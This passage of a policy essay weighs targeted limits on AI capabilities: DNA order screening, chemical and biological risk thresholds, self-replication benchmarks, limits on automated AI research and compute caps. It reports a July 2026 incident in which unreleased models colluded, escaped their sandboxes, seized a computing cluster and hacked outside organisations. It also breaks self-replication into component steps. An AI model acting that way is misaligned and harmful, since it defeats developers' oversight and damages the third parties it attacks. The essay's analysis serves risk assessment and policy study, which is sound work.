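A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. Screening doesn't change the models, so someone who uses Evo 2 to study a human gene loses nothing. Most legitimate laboratories would lose at most a little time if the software flagged an order. Screening can therefore increase the delay d while keeping s small, which is hard to do by altering a model.

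Screening DNA orders should also hold up better as AI improves, because a coding agent can help someone retrain a model but can't make a company ship DNA. Righetti and colleagues recommend mandatory screening partly for this reason.

The obvious weakness of screening is that a buyer can look for a company that doesn't do it. The 2023 executive order led to a federal screening framework, but it applied only to federally funded research, and in May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it. Screening may also miss AI-generated designs that don't closely resemble anything on a list of known dangers. AI can help with this too. Righetti and colleagues cite work from 2025 on identifying novel designs that current systems miss. Screening doesn't address chemical weapons or biological agents obtained without ordering DNA, so it can't replace safeguards on general models that give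 advice about both.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic tests separately for help with known weapons, which corresponds to the floor, and help with new ones, which corresponds to the ceiling. It calls the thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 (for chemical and biological), and both concern weapons that could do catastrophic damage. With a CB-2 model, a well-funded team could get from designing a weapon to using it without recruiting a world-leading specialist. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 draws a similar line between its "High" and "Critical" levels.

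Anthropic has treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 since before Mythos 5, but calls this a cautious assumption because it is hard to be sure. It places none of the models assessed in these system cards above CB-2, though it has become less confident in that judgment. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic again judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the current version, describes biology skills advanced enough that people could misuse them to create dangerous weapons.

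Part of the uncertainty comes from the tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the biosecurity group SecureBio found that it beat every human expert's score on tests of biological knowledge, while the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. Once a model outscores all the experts, such a test can no longer show how close it is to replacing one. Opus 5 equalled or slightly beat Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests, yet the company concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. These are slow and costly to repeat, which is a problem if a restriction is supposed to begin when a model reaches a certain level of capability.

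Anthropic can still release a model that reaches CB-1 with the capability intact. It uses classifiers to check conversations as they happen, with exemptions for approved users, and protects the weights against theft. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that the classifiers send users to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Someone whose innocent question is flagged gets a worse answer, but can still use Fable 5 for everything else.

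Safeguards this broad can still leave gaps. The engineer who retrained Evo 2 using Claude Code, some months before Fable 5 appeared, met no refusals or questions about the purpose of the work. Righetti and colleagues want AI companies to test whether their general models can modify or build dangerous biological models, and to extend their safeguards to cover this. They expect extending the safeguards to be difficult, because a classifier would have to distinguish harmful programming from the legitimate programming biologists do every day.

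## Self-replication and AI research as targets

*Autonomous replication* is an AI system's ability to obtain resources, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help. The skills behind it and behind automated AI research are very hard to separate from useful ones, because both combine ordinary skills that companies already sell, such as programming, running servers and working for hours without supervision. Someone who wants to keep a model from designing viruses can at least look for virology in its training data, but neither of these capabilities has a separate subject to look for.

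### The parts of self-replication

Replication is dangerous mainly because a developer can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's machines. To get that far, a model has to do four things:

- *Obtain money and computing power.* Renting chips from a cloud company takes a means of payment and often some proof of identity.
- *Copy its weights.* The file is large and sits behind the developer's security, so this part may involve hacking.
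- *Set up on new machines.* The model has to install and configure the software that runs it, as engineers do every day.
- *Persist.* The copy has to recover from crashes, keep paying for its machines, and move when somebody shuts it down.

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides replication in much the same way and contains 20 families of tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families, and on the hardest versions of 9. Models could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of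 replicating.

A 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is a low threshold. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds about once in fifteen attempts meets it. Real replication also requires all four parts to work. If the parts are also independent, a model with a 50% chance at each part would replicate about 6% of the time, while one with a 90% chance at each would do so about 66% of the time. The ability to replicate can therefore emerge much faster than progress on any one part would suggest.

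The institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Even these figures are old, and general progress since then has probably helped most with persistence, one of the models' weak points in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes growth in the length of software tasks that models can finish, measured by how long the tasks take people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could finish tasks of about an hour and a half. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 could finish 12-hour tasks, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

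An accident in July 2026 gave more direct evidence. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models found ways to communicate during training and internal testing. They exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and shared exploits, which they used to escape their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them), take control of an OpenAI computing cluster, and start a swarm of agents with internet access. The swarm hacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, whose breach prompted Altman's remark about "hardening" society. The models had obtained computing power and started new agents on it, which comes close to two of the four parts. But the cluster belonged to the company that already held the weights, so the models didn't have to smuggle out a large file or pay for machines.

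A developer could hardly train these skills away, because a model that can't install software or recover from a crash would be useless to most of its customers. Defenders do have one advantage, since blocking any single step is enough to stop self-replication. Developers can guard their weights more closely, and cloud companies can check who is renting large numbers of chips. Like DNA screening, these measures leave the model as capable as before, and they also work against human thieves. They are weaker against a model that can find a human accomplice to pass the identity check.

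### Assuming that models can escape

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan disagree about whether safety should depend on replication being difficult. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks people should assume that every model can escape and reproduce itself, partly to be conservative but mainly because of how safeguards fail. In his view, if everything depends on keeping models contained, the first to escape may be a very strong one, and society will have had no practice dealing with escaped models. If weak models spread first, people can build defenses and strengthen them as the models improve.

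Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, replies that Narayanan assumes defence will beat attack as both sides get better AI, and that there will be a clear warning if he is wrong. She doubts the first assumption because misaligned systems might cooperate to undermine human control, so people couldn't rely on some AI systems to keep others in check. Narayanan accepts that he assumes both. He says that if the warning never comes, the most likely reason is that people weren't measuring the right things.

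The July accident gives some support to both Narayanan's view and Cotra's. It was a limited failure that people could learn from, as Narayanan would hope, but it also involved many copies of a model helping one another get past their restrictions, which is close to what Cotra fears. Neither view gives much reason to target replication itself. Narayanan's view supports building defences that still work after an escape. Cotra believes people shouldn't go beyond some level of capability without safeguards that may take years to build, which supports a more general limit.

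### MacAskill's proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability. In a note for Forethought, a research organisation, he argues that progress will probably become extremely fast once AI fully automates this research. AI might then advance quickly from systems that are easy to control to superintelligence that isn't, and a developer could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage.

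Proposals for an international AI project usually give it control of all frontier training, often defined by a compute threshold. MacAskill would give it a monopoly only on training runs that exceed the threshold and are meant to produce AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research and engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. In one version they would need permission for every run above the threshold and would have to accept oversight. In a riskier version they would need no permission, but making a system that meaningfully improves the automation of AI research would be illegal.

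He also wants governments to speed up what he calls "artificial wisdom", which includes AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, rapid education, and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy systems that meet a set standard. Ideally these systems would become superhuman in their fields, as chess programs have, before anyone builds more dangerous ones. Sharing them with a rival country could even help, since a treaty is easier to reach if both sides can see what they would gain from it.

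AI is currently developing in nearly the opposite order. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers both kinds of ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Subsidies for artificial wisdom would therefore have to overcome a technical difficulty as well as a lack of demand.

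### Could anyone enforce it?

MacAskill expects that few companies could afford training runs above a high threshold, which would make intense oversight practical. The international project could test models at intervals during training or place its own supervisors in the company. A company that cheated would risk exposure by whistleblowers, a ban on further training and prison for its staff. Companies could still comply and make large profits from AI that can't do AI research. He compares the rule to the law against financial fraud, which works even though nobody can list every form of fraud in advance.

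The small number of companies is a good reason to think inspectors could find the training runs, at least in countries that let them in. Anthropic is more pessimistic about agreements between countries. It says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many other uses, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead.

But even inspectors who find every run still have to judge what each one is for. The comparison with fraud is weakest here, because an honest business can normally avoid deceiving its customers, but an honest developer of programming tools can hardly avoid making AI research easier to automate. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Other software companies buy much the same skill, so a model without it would lose a large part of its market. Developers therefore have a stronger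 incentive to cheat than MacAskill supposes.

If his rule applies to a developer's aim, a company can avoid it by truthfully saying that it is building a programming assistant. Anthropic's Opus 5 became much better at hacking although the company didn't deliberately train it for that, and a model could easily become good at AI research the same way. If the rule applies to the result instead, nearly every better frontier model might break it, which would make it a limit on AI progress in general.

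MacAskill concedes that his plan may not cover every dangerous capability, and that third parties might fine-tune or otherwise modify a permitted model until it has prohibited capabilities. Modification looks like the more serious problem when the prohibited capability is AI research. A filter on biology can at least leave an attacker short of good data, but papers and code on machine learning are public and plentiful. The two conditions also leave a loophole. One company could train a large general model with no forbidden aim, and another could then train it further on AI research with far less computation than the threshold. Neither run would meet both conditions. A regulator could close the loophole by counting all the computation used to train a model, including its original training, but that wouldn't stop somebody from retraining an open-weight model in private.

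### Where to draw the line

A reader of MacAskill's note asked how anyone could draw a bright line around AI that meaningfully does AI research. One natural place to draw it is between engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, and what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

Models are already very good at the engineering. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so they don't measure gains in real training, but they are useful for comparing models. An inspector could set a limit on a test like this, but any model that got better at ordinary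 programming would soon reach it.

Models' judgement is lagging, though it is improving too. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which was given the outcome of each session, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 64%. In a different set of moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

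A regulator might allow AI to do engineering but restrict its research judgement. That would leave useful programming tools alone, but it has two drawbacks. First, Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which needs more engineering than inspiration. If so, AI could greatly speed up research even while people still choose the goals. Second, research judgement is probably close to what a model needs for forecasting or policy analysis, so restricting it could also hold back artificial wisdom.

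### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR has tried to measure the speedup from inside Anthropic, where a small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff over eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

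The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of general capability. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

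Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August. Mowshowitz replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

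If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra now works at METR, though not on this assessment.) Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so AI would have to make algorithms improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or roughly 4 to 9 times. She thinks the figure today may be about 10, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

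Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. He uses a similar model:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, from people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If AI multiplies L by four and C stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If a company also buys four times as much research computing, progress becomes four times as fast. The company has good reason to buy the extra computing if its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

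METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. A rule against fully autonomous AI research would therefore have permitted everything that has happened so far, including the doubling.

### Waiting before using a new model

Recent proposals mostly restrict how the skill is used, not the skill itself. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from routine jobs that AI has done for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a model that builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks no company should attempt the latter. To draw a line between these extremes, he proposes a legal waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified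 agency could lengthen it substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic announced the experiment together with the six-week delay to pretraining.

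How much time does a wait gain? The company can continue its research with the previous model, so it doesn't lose the whole period. If the wait lasts w days and research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the loss is

w × (1 − 1/r) days.

Suppose the new model makes research 25% faster. A 14-day wait would then set research back by 2.8 days, and a 90-day wait by 18 days. At today's pace, Anthropic's experiment therefore slows progress very little.

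A waiting period would matter more if AI systems started to build their successors quickly. If each model could build its successor in a week, and older models contributed almost nothing by comparison, a 14-day wait would lengthen each generation from 7 days to 21, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 97. This is the situation Amodei has in mind when he says a waiting period would keep AI from accelerating out of control.

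Even then, 14 days may be far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that people lose control six generations after rapid self-improvement begins. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and he considers even this estimate generous. With 60 to 90 days per generation, the total would be between a year and a year and a half, long enough for some institutional work, but only if rival companies were waiting too. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer period alone. He argues that a company that believes its work might destroy the world should delay it whatever its competitors do.

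A waiting period leaves research skill in the model, so nobody has to separate it from the model's other skills. The difficulty becomes deciding which research counts as aimed at improving capabilities. In one project, Anthropic's agents worked on the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was for the stronger model to perform almost as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap to that level in about a week, and the agents closed 97%, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A method like that could make AI both safer and more capable, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to call it safety research.

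Outside inspectors could examine such cases, but only with good access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. A cap on research computing, such as the one Larsen and Dean propose, would need the same information. Sceptics may find transparency the easiest part of such a rule to accept. Narayanan, who opposes restricting open-weight models on present evidence, strongly supports measuring how AI companies use their systems internally.

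### Targeted in form, general in effect

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast AI would progress if a rule stopped a company from using any AI in its research. The table gives the pace of progress relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, assuming that removing AI would remove only AI's share of the acceleration.

| Assumption | Pace now | Pace without AI's help | Reduction |
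|---|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimate, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| The same pace, with 50% due to AI (more than Tadepalli allows) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| METR's estimate for all developers' models, with 80% due to AI | 1.4 | 1.1 | 23% |

A ban would cover a single activity, but the entire reduction would be in the general capability of future models. In the exposure formula, a 40% cut gives a k of about 1.7, the same as a general slowdown of that size. But the ban does directly address the danger that AI improves itself faster than people can follow.

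The slowdown would still be mild by past standards, since progress without AI's help is at least as fast in every row as it was in 2025. The slowdown would grow if AI came to do more of the research, but people would then mostly lose the acceleration from AI and keep roughly the earlier pace.

Fist and Khan argue that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall. They propose a plan to be used only if the risks prove serious. Governments would identify the research activities likely to be severely dangerous and set thresholds for them. Companies would then have incentives to move people and computing power into spreading existing AI through the economy, including specialised tools like AlphaFold, and into making further automation safer, for example by using AI to repair flaws in open-source software.

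This is plausible for the many uses that today's models could support but that few people have adopted. It's less convincing for discoveries that need a better model than anyone has, because those would still be delayed however well companies used current models. Fist and Khan leave open which activities the thresholds should cover. One reader pointed out that their plan also calls for extending the American lead in AI, which would seem to require continued work on the capabilities they want to pace.

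Unlike a limit on skill, a limit on use lets defenders keep the model as a tool. During Anthropic's 14 days, the new model can still look for software flaws or help with safety research, whereas removing the skill would take those uses away from everyone. But a limit on use, like other limits on access, fails once someone steals or publishes the weights.

Even so, a thief with the weights would also need computing power. In Tadepalli's model, labour produces little progress without computing power for experiments, and frontier experiments need a lot of it. Large data centres are therefore a physical bottleneck for automated AI research, as DNA synthesis is for pathogens. Autonomous replication needs much less computing power, only enough to run a copy.

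## Limits on training compute

The large data centres that automated AI research needs also make a general slowdown enforceable. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. An auditor can count the operations the chips perform, and suppliers can withhold them from a buyer, which nobody can do with software once it has spread. There are also few suppliers to supervise, since ASML, which makes the machines used to produce chips, has hardly any rivals, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

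Unlike uranium, chips can also be made with built-in limits on their use. A chip might perform only a licensed number of operations before it needed new permission, much as in Buterin's plan for weekly signatures. It might also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, but a developer knows in advance roughly how many operations a training run will take. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

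### Thresholds that trigger duties

A compute *threshold* imposes duties on developers whose training runs exceed it, while a *cap* forbids such runs. The compute limits in current European and American law are thresholds. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the European Union's threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and those of California and New York at 10²⁶ FLOP.

That tenfold difference affects many companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on one training run, while many companies had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the same argument against a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He said it could burden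 smaller developers and help their richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers above its compute threshold to publish transparency reports and tell the state about safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner in urgent cases, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state risk assessments. A California Assembly analysis notes that legislators raised the revenue cutoff for "large" developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill.

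These duties hardly slow training. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have followed its example. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise recommends using a threshold as a filter to trigger further scrutiny. California may soon go further. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Such a cap would limit an activity rather than compute itself.

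### Two proposed caps

Aguirre would forbid any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. No model had used that much when he wrote in March 2025, but if Sacks is right, the leading models have now reached about that level. Aguirre would also bar any AI system from running faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the full output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

He intends these caps as a backstop against superintelligence. For systems below the caps, the rules would depend on autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much human oversight, and in generality if it can do many things its developer never trained it for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and a self-driving car only in autonomy.

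A developer whose system was strong in two of these would have to register it before training and pass safety audits before releasing it. For a system strong in all three, the government would have to approve a safety plan before training began. The developer would also face *strict liability*, which means paying for harm even if nobody can prove the developer was at fault. The developer could avoid strict liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This would give companies a financial reason to build tools instead of general agents.

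Unlike the cap, these tiers depend on the three properties being separable. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable model may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. Models that finish 16-hour programming tasks on their own probably have all three properties already, so the strictest tier below the cap would cover the leading companies' main products.

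The international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a far lower cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must disclose its code and data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.
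- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

The limit on clusters supports the limit on training by making large runs slow. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴. The agreement's technical body could permit larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it judged safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption.

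Some published models already exceed this cap, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because better algorithms will make a run of any given size more capable. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had and required them to scrap dozens of warships.

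| Limit | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitoring | 10²² | Inspection and approval |
| MIRI, further training of existing models | 10²³ | Ban |
| MIRI, new models | 10²⁴ | Ban, with exemptions |
| European Union | 10²⁵ | Legal duties |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10²⁵ | Reports to a regulator |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Legal duties |
| Aguirre, cap | 10²⁷ | Ban |

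### How much a cap slows progress

A cap on training compute doesn't stop progress, because better algorithms and data keep raising effective compute. Suppose training compute normally grows c-fold a year and efficiency a-fold. Effective compute then grows ca-fold. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the normal rate of progress is ln(ca), or ln c + ln a. Freezing training compute removes the first term, so the share of progress that remains is

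ln a / ln(ca).

With c = 4 and a = 3, this is 1.10 / 2.48, or 44%. What was a month of AI progress then takes about 2.3 months, so k is about 2.3 in the exposure formula.

Those values come from 2024 estimates, cited by Scher and colleagues, that compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. If compute grows fivefold, the share is 41%. Efficiency has probably improved faster since 2024, because METR doesn't attribute the recent acceleration to training compute. If efficiency accounts for all of the acceleration, and METR's measure tracks the logarithm of effective compute, we can work out what a freeze would do now, keeping c at 4.

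| Pace before the freeze (2024–25 = 1) | Implied efficiency gain per year | Share of progress left | Pace after the freeze (2024–25 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3-fold | 44% | 0.44 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 8-fold | 60% | 0.84 |
| 2.0 (Anthropic) | 36-fold | 72% | 1.44 |

These figures are rough, and the method may not support an estimate as high as a 36-fold yearly gain. Still, they suggest a freeze would slow progress much less today than it would have two years ago. If the figure for Anthropic is right, the company would improve its models faster under a freeze than it did in 2025, when it had no cap.

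A cap would slow progress more if finding better algorithms requires large experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress depends on research compute raised to the power 0.45. Suppose a cap also froze research compute that would otherwise have quadrupled in a year. By the end of that year, efficiency would be improving 54% as fast as it would without the freeze, and with c = 4 and a = 3, the share of progress left would fall from 44% to 24%.

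That estimate is probably too pessimistic about what researchers could do under a cap on single training runs. They could use the spare chips for many smaller experiments, unless a separate rule limited research computing too. But they couldn't test new methods at the largest scale, and a method that looks useless in a small model sometimes works well in a big one. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates, and exactly where depends on how well small experiments predict large ones.

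Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They conclude that a cap would fail without limits on research. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's run of 10²⁷ after 6.3 years, and one H100 chip would do the work of 16 today after two and a half years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider wrong even if it were possible.

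Their agreement therefore also prohibits research that advances frontier AI. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Aguirre would instead let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve. To stop progress completely, the agency would have to divide the cap each year by the factor by which algorithmic efficiency had grown. He accepts that if efficiency in the most capable systems rises as fast as it has in image recognition, about 2.5-fold a year, a compute limit won't be useful for long.

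### Who catches up

Rising efficiency also changes who can build a given model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this in two steps:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on a training run, fₕ converts that money into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the *performance effect*, the same amount of money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders can move ahead again.

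Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first at the richest companies and spread later. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before they spread a critical period, when governments can prepare and those companies can use their better models for defence.

A cap could shorten that period. Once the leaders reach it, they can't stay ahead by spending more, only by using better algorithms and data. Smaller developers still benefit from cheaper chips until they too can afford the largest legal run. If chips give twice as much computing per dollar every two years and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cost of a given performance falls about 4.2-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.3 million in three years. A cap at the frontier would delay the next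 dangerous capability but leave less warning before it spread, and it wouldn't slow the spread of existing capabilities. MIRI's much lower cap would slow that spread too, at least for models that someone has to train from scratch.

### Distillation and longer reasoning

A developer can get around a cap by *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model acquires some of the larger one's ability without repeating the larger one's training. If the larger model predates the cap, both training runs may be legal.

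Aguirre would close this loophole by counting the larger model's compute toward the smaller one's total. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because anyone can collect a public model's answers and much ordinary web text now comes from AI.

Distillation also means that a slowdown by the leading developers slows those who copy them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China in raw capability at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Scher and colleagues had estimated that catching up would take around six months. By either estimate, a cap in one country would gain at most about a year before a rival took the lead.

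Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or running many copies at once. A training cap doesn't limit this, but Aguirre's speed limit would for very large systems only. MIRI's agreement mostly doesn't restrict running models, because controlling that would require much more intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop training before anyone has a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. A training cap will be less effective on its own the longer governments wait to adopt it.

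### The jump when a cap ends

While a cap is in force, companies will probably keep buying chips to serve their customers, and they could use those chips for training as soon as the cap ends. This stock of chips is the hardware part of an *overhang*. If training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, a three-year freeze could end in a 64-fold increase. AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and worries that it would cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

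In the worst case, the jump when the cap ends immediately makes up for all the progress the cap held back. If the cap lasts 24 months and allows 44% of normal progress, the capped period brings only 10.6 months' worth. A danger that needs 12 months of normal progress would then arrive in month 24 instead of month 12, which gives people an extra year. But a danger that needs 36 months of progress would still arrive in month 36, and people would have to cope with 13.4 months' worth of progress all at once when the cap ends.

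Even with a complete overhang, where AI capabilities jump to the level they would have reached without the cap, the cap still delays dangers that would have arrived while it was in force. That delay is valuable because some work has to happen in sequence. A hospital can't replace its computers before it has a budget, and a safety researcher often needs the result of one experiment to design the next. Adding people or AI systems later doesn't fully make up for lost years. The benefit of the delay could outweigh the harm from the jump if people use the time well and the jump doesn't bring a danger they could have handled at a slower pace.

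Regulators could soften the jump by raising the cap in steps, for instance fourfold every six months. This would work for a planned ending but not for a collapse. Destroying the chips beforehand would make a collapse safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues considered this but chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing models.

The value of a delay also depends on when the cap starts. AI Futures Project argues that an extra month is more useful later, when more capable AI can help with safety research. Its members are confident that AI development should slow sharply once companies would rather fire all their programmers than give up AI. They disagree about whether it should slow that much today, but all favour trying out milder limits now.

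Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, uses "overhang" differently, to mean problems that build up at AI companies because their models improve so quickly. Slowing down would reduce those problems, so he thinks the companies' calls for pacing are sincere but also commercially convenient. If he is right, the leading companies may accept a cap on training compute more readily than expected.

### Which dangers a cap delays

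A cap on training compute works best against dangers that depend on general ability and that no model yet poses. These include an AI system that escapes human control by outplanning its overseers, and perhaps one that could replace the rare specialists who design new weapons.

A cap at today's frontier would come too late to prevent some dangerous hacking capabilities. Models that can build exploits for modern browsers already exist, and the access effect will let more developers build models with that skill. Slowing AI after a danger has arrived can't shorten the time people are exposed to it, and lengthens that time if defenders are waiting for a better model to find and repair flaws. A cap would still delay more advanced hacking, including attacks on networks whose defenders respond.

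Most biological design models use too little training compute for a cap to stop them. Even MIRI's proposed cap would forbid only the largest, such as the bigger version of Evo 2, whose weights are already public.

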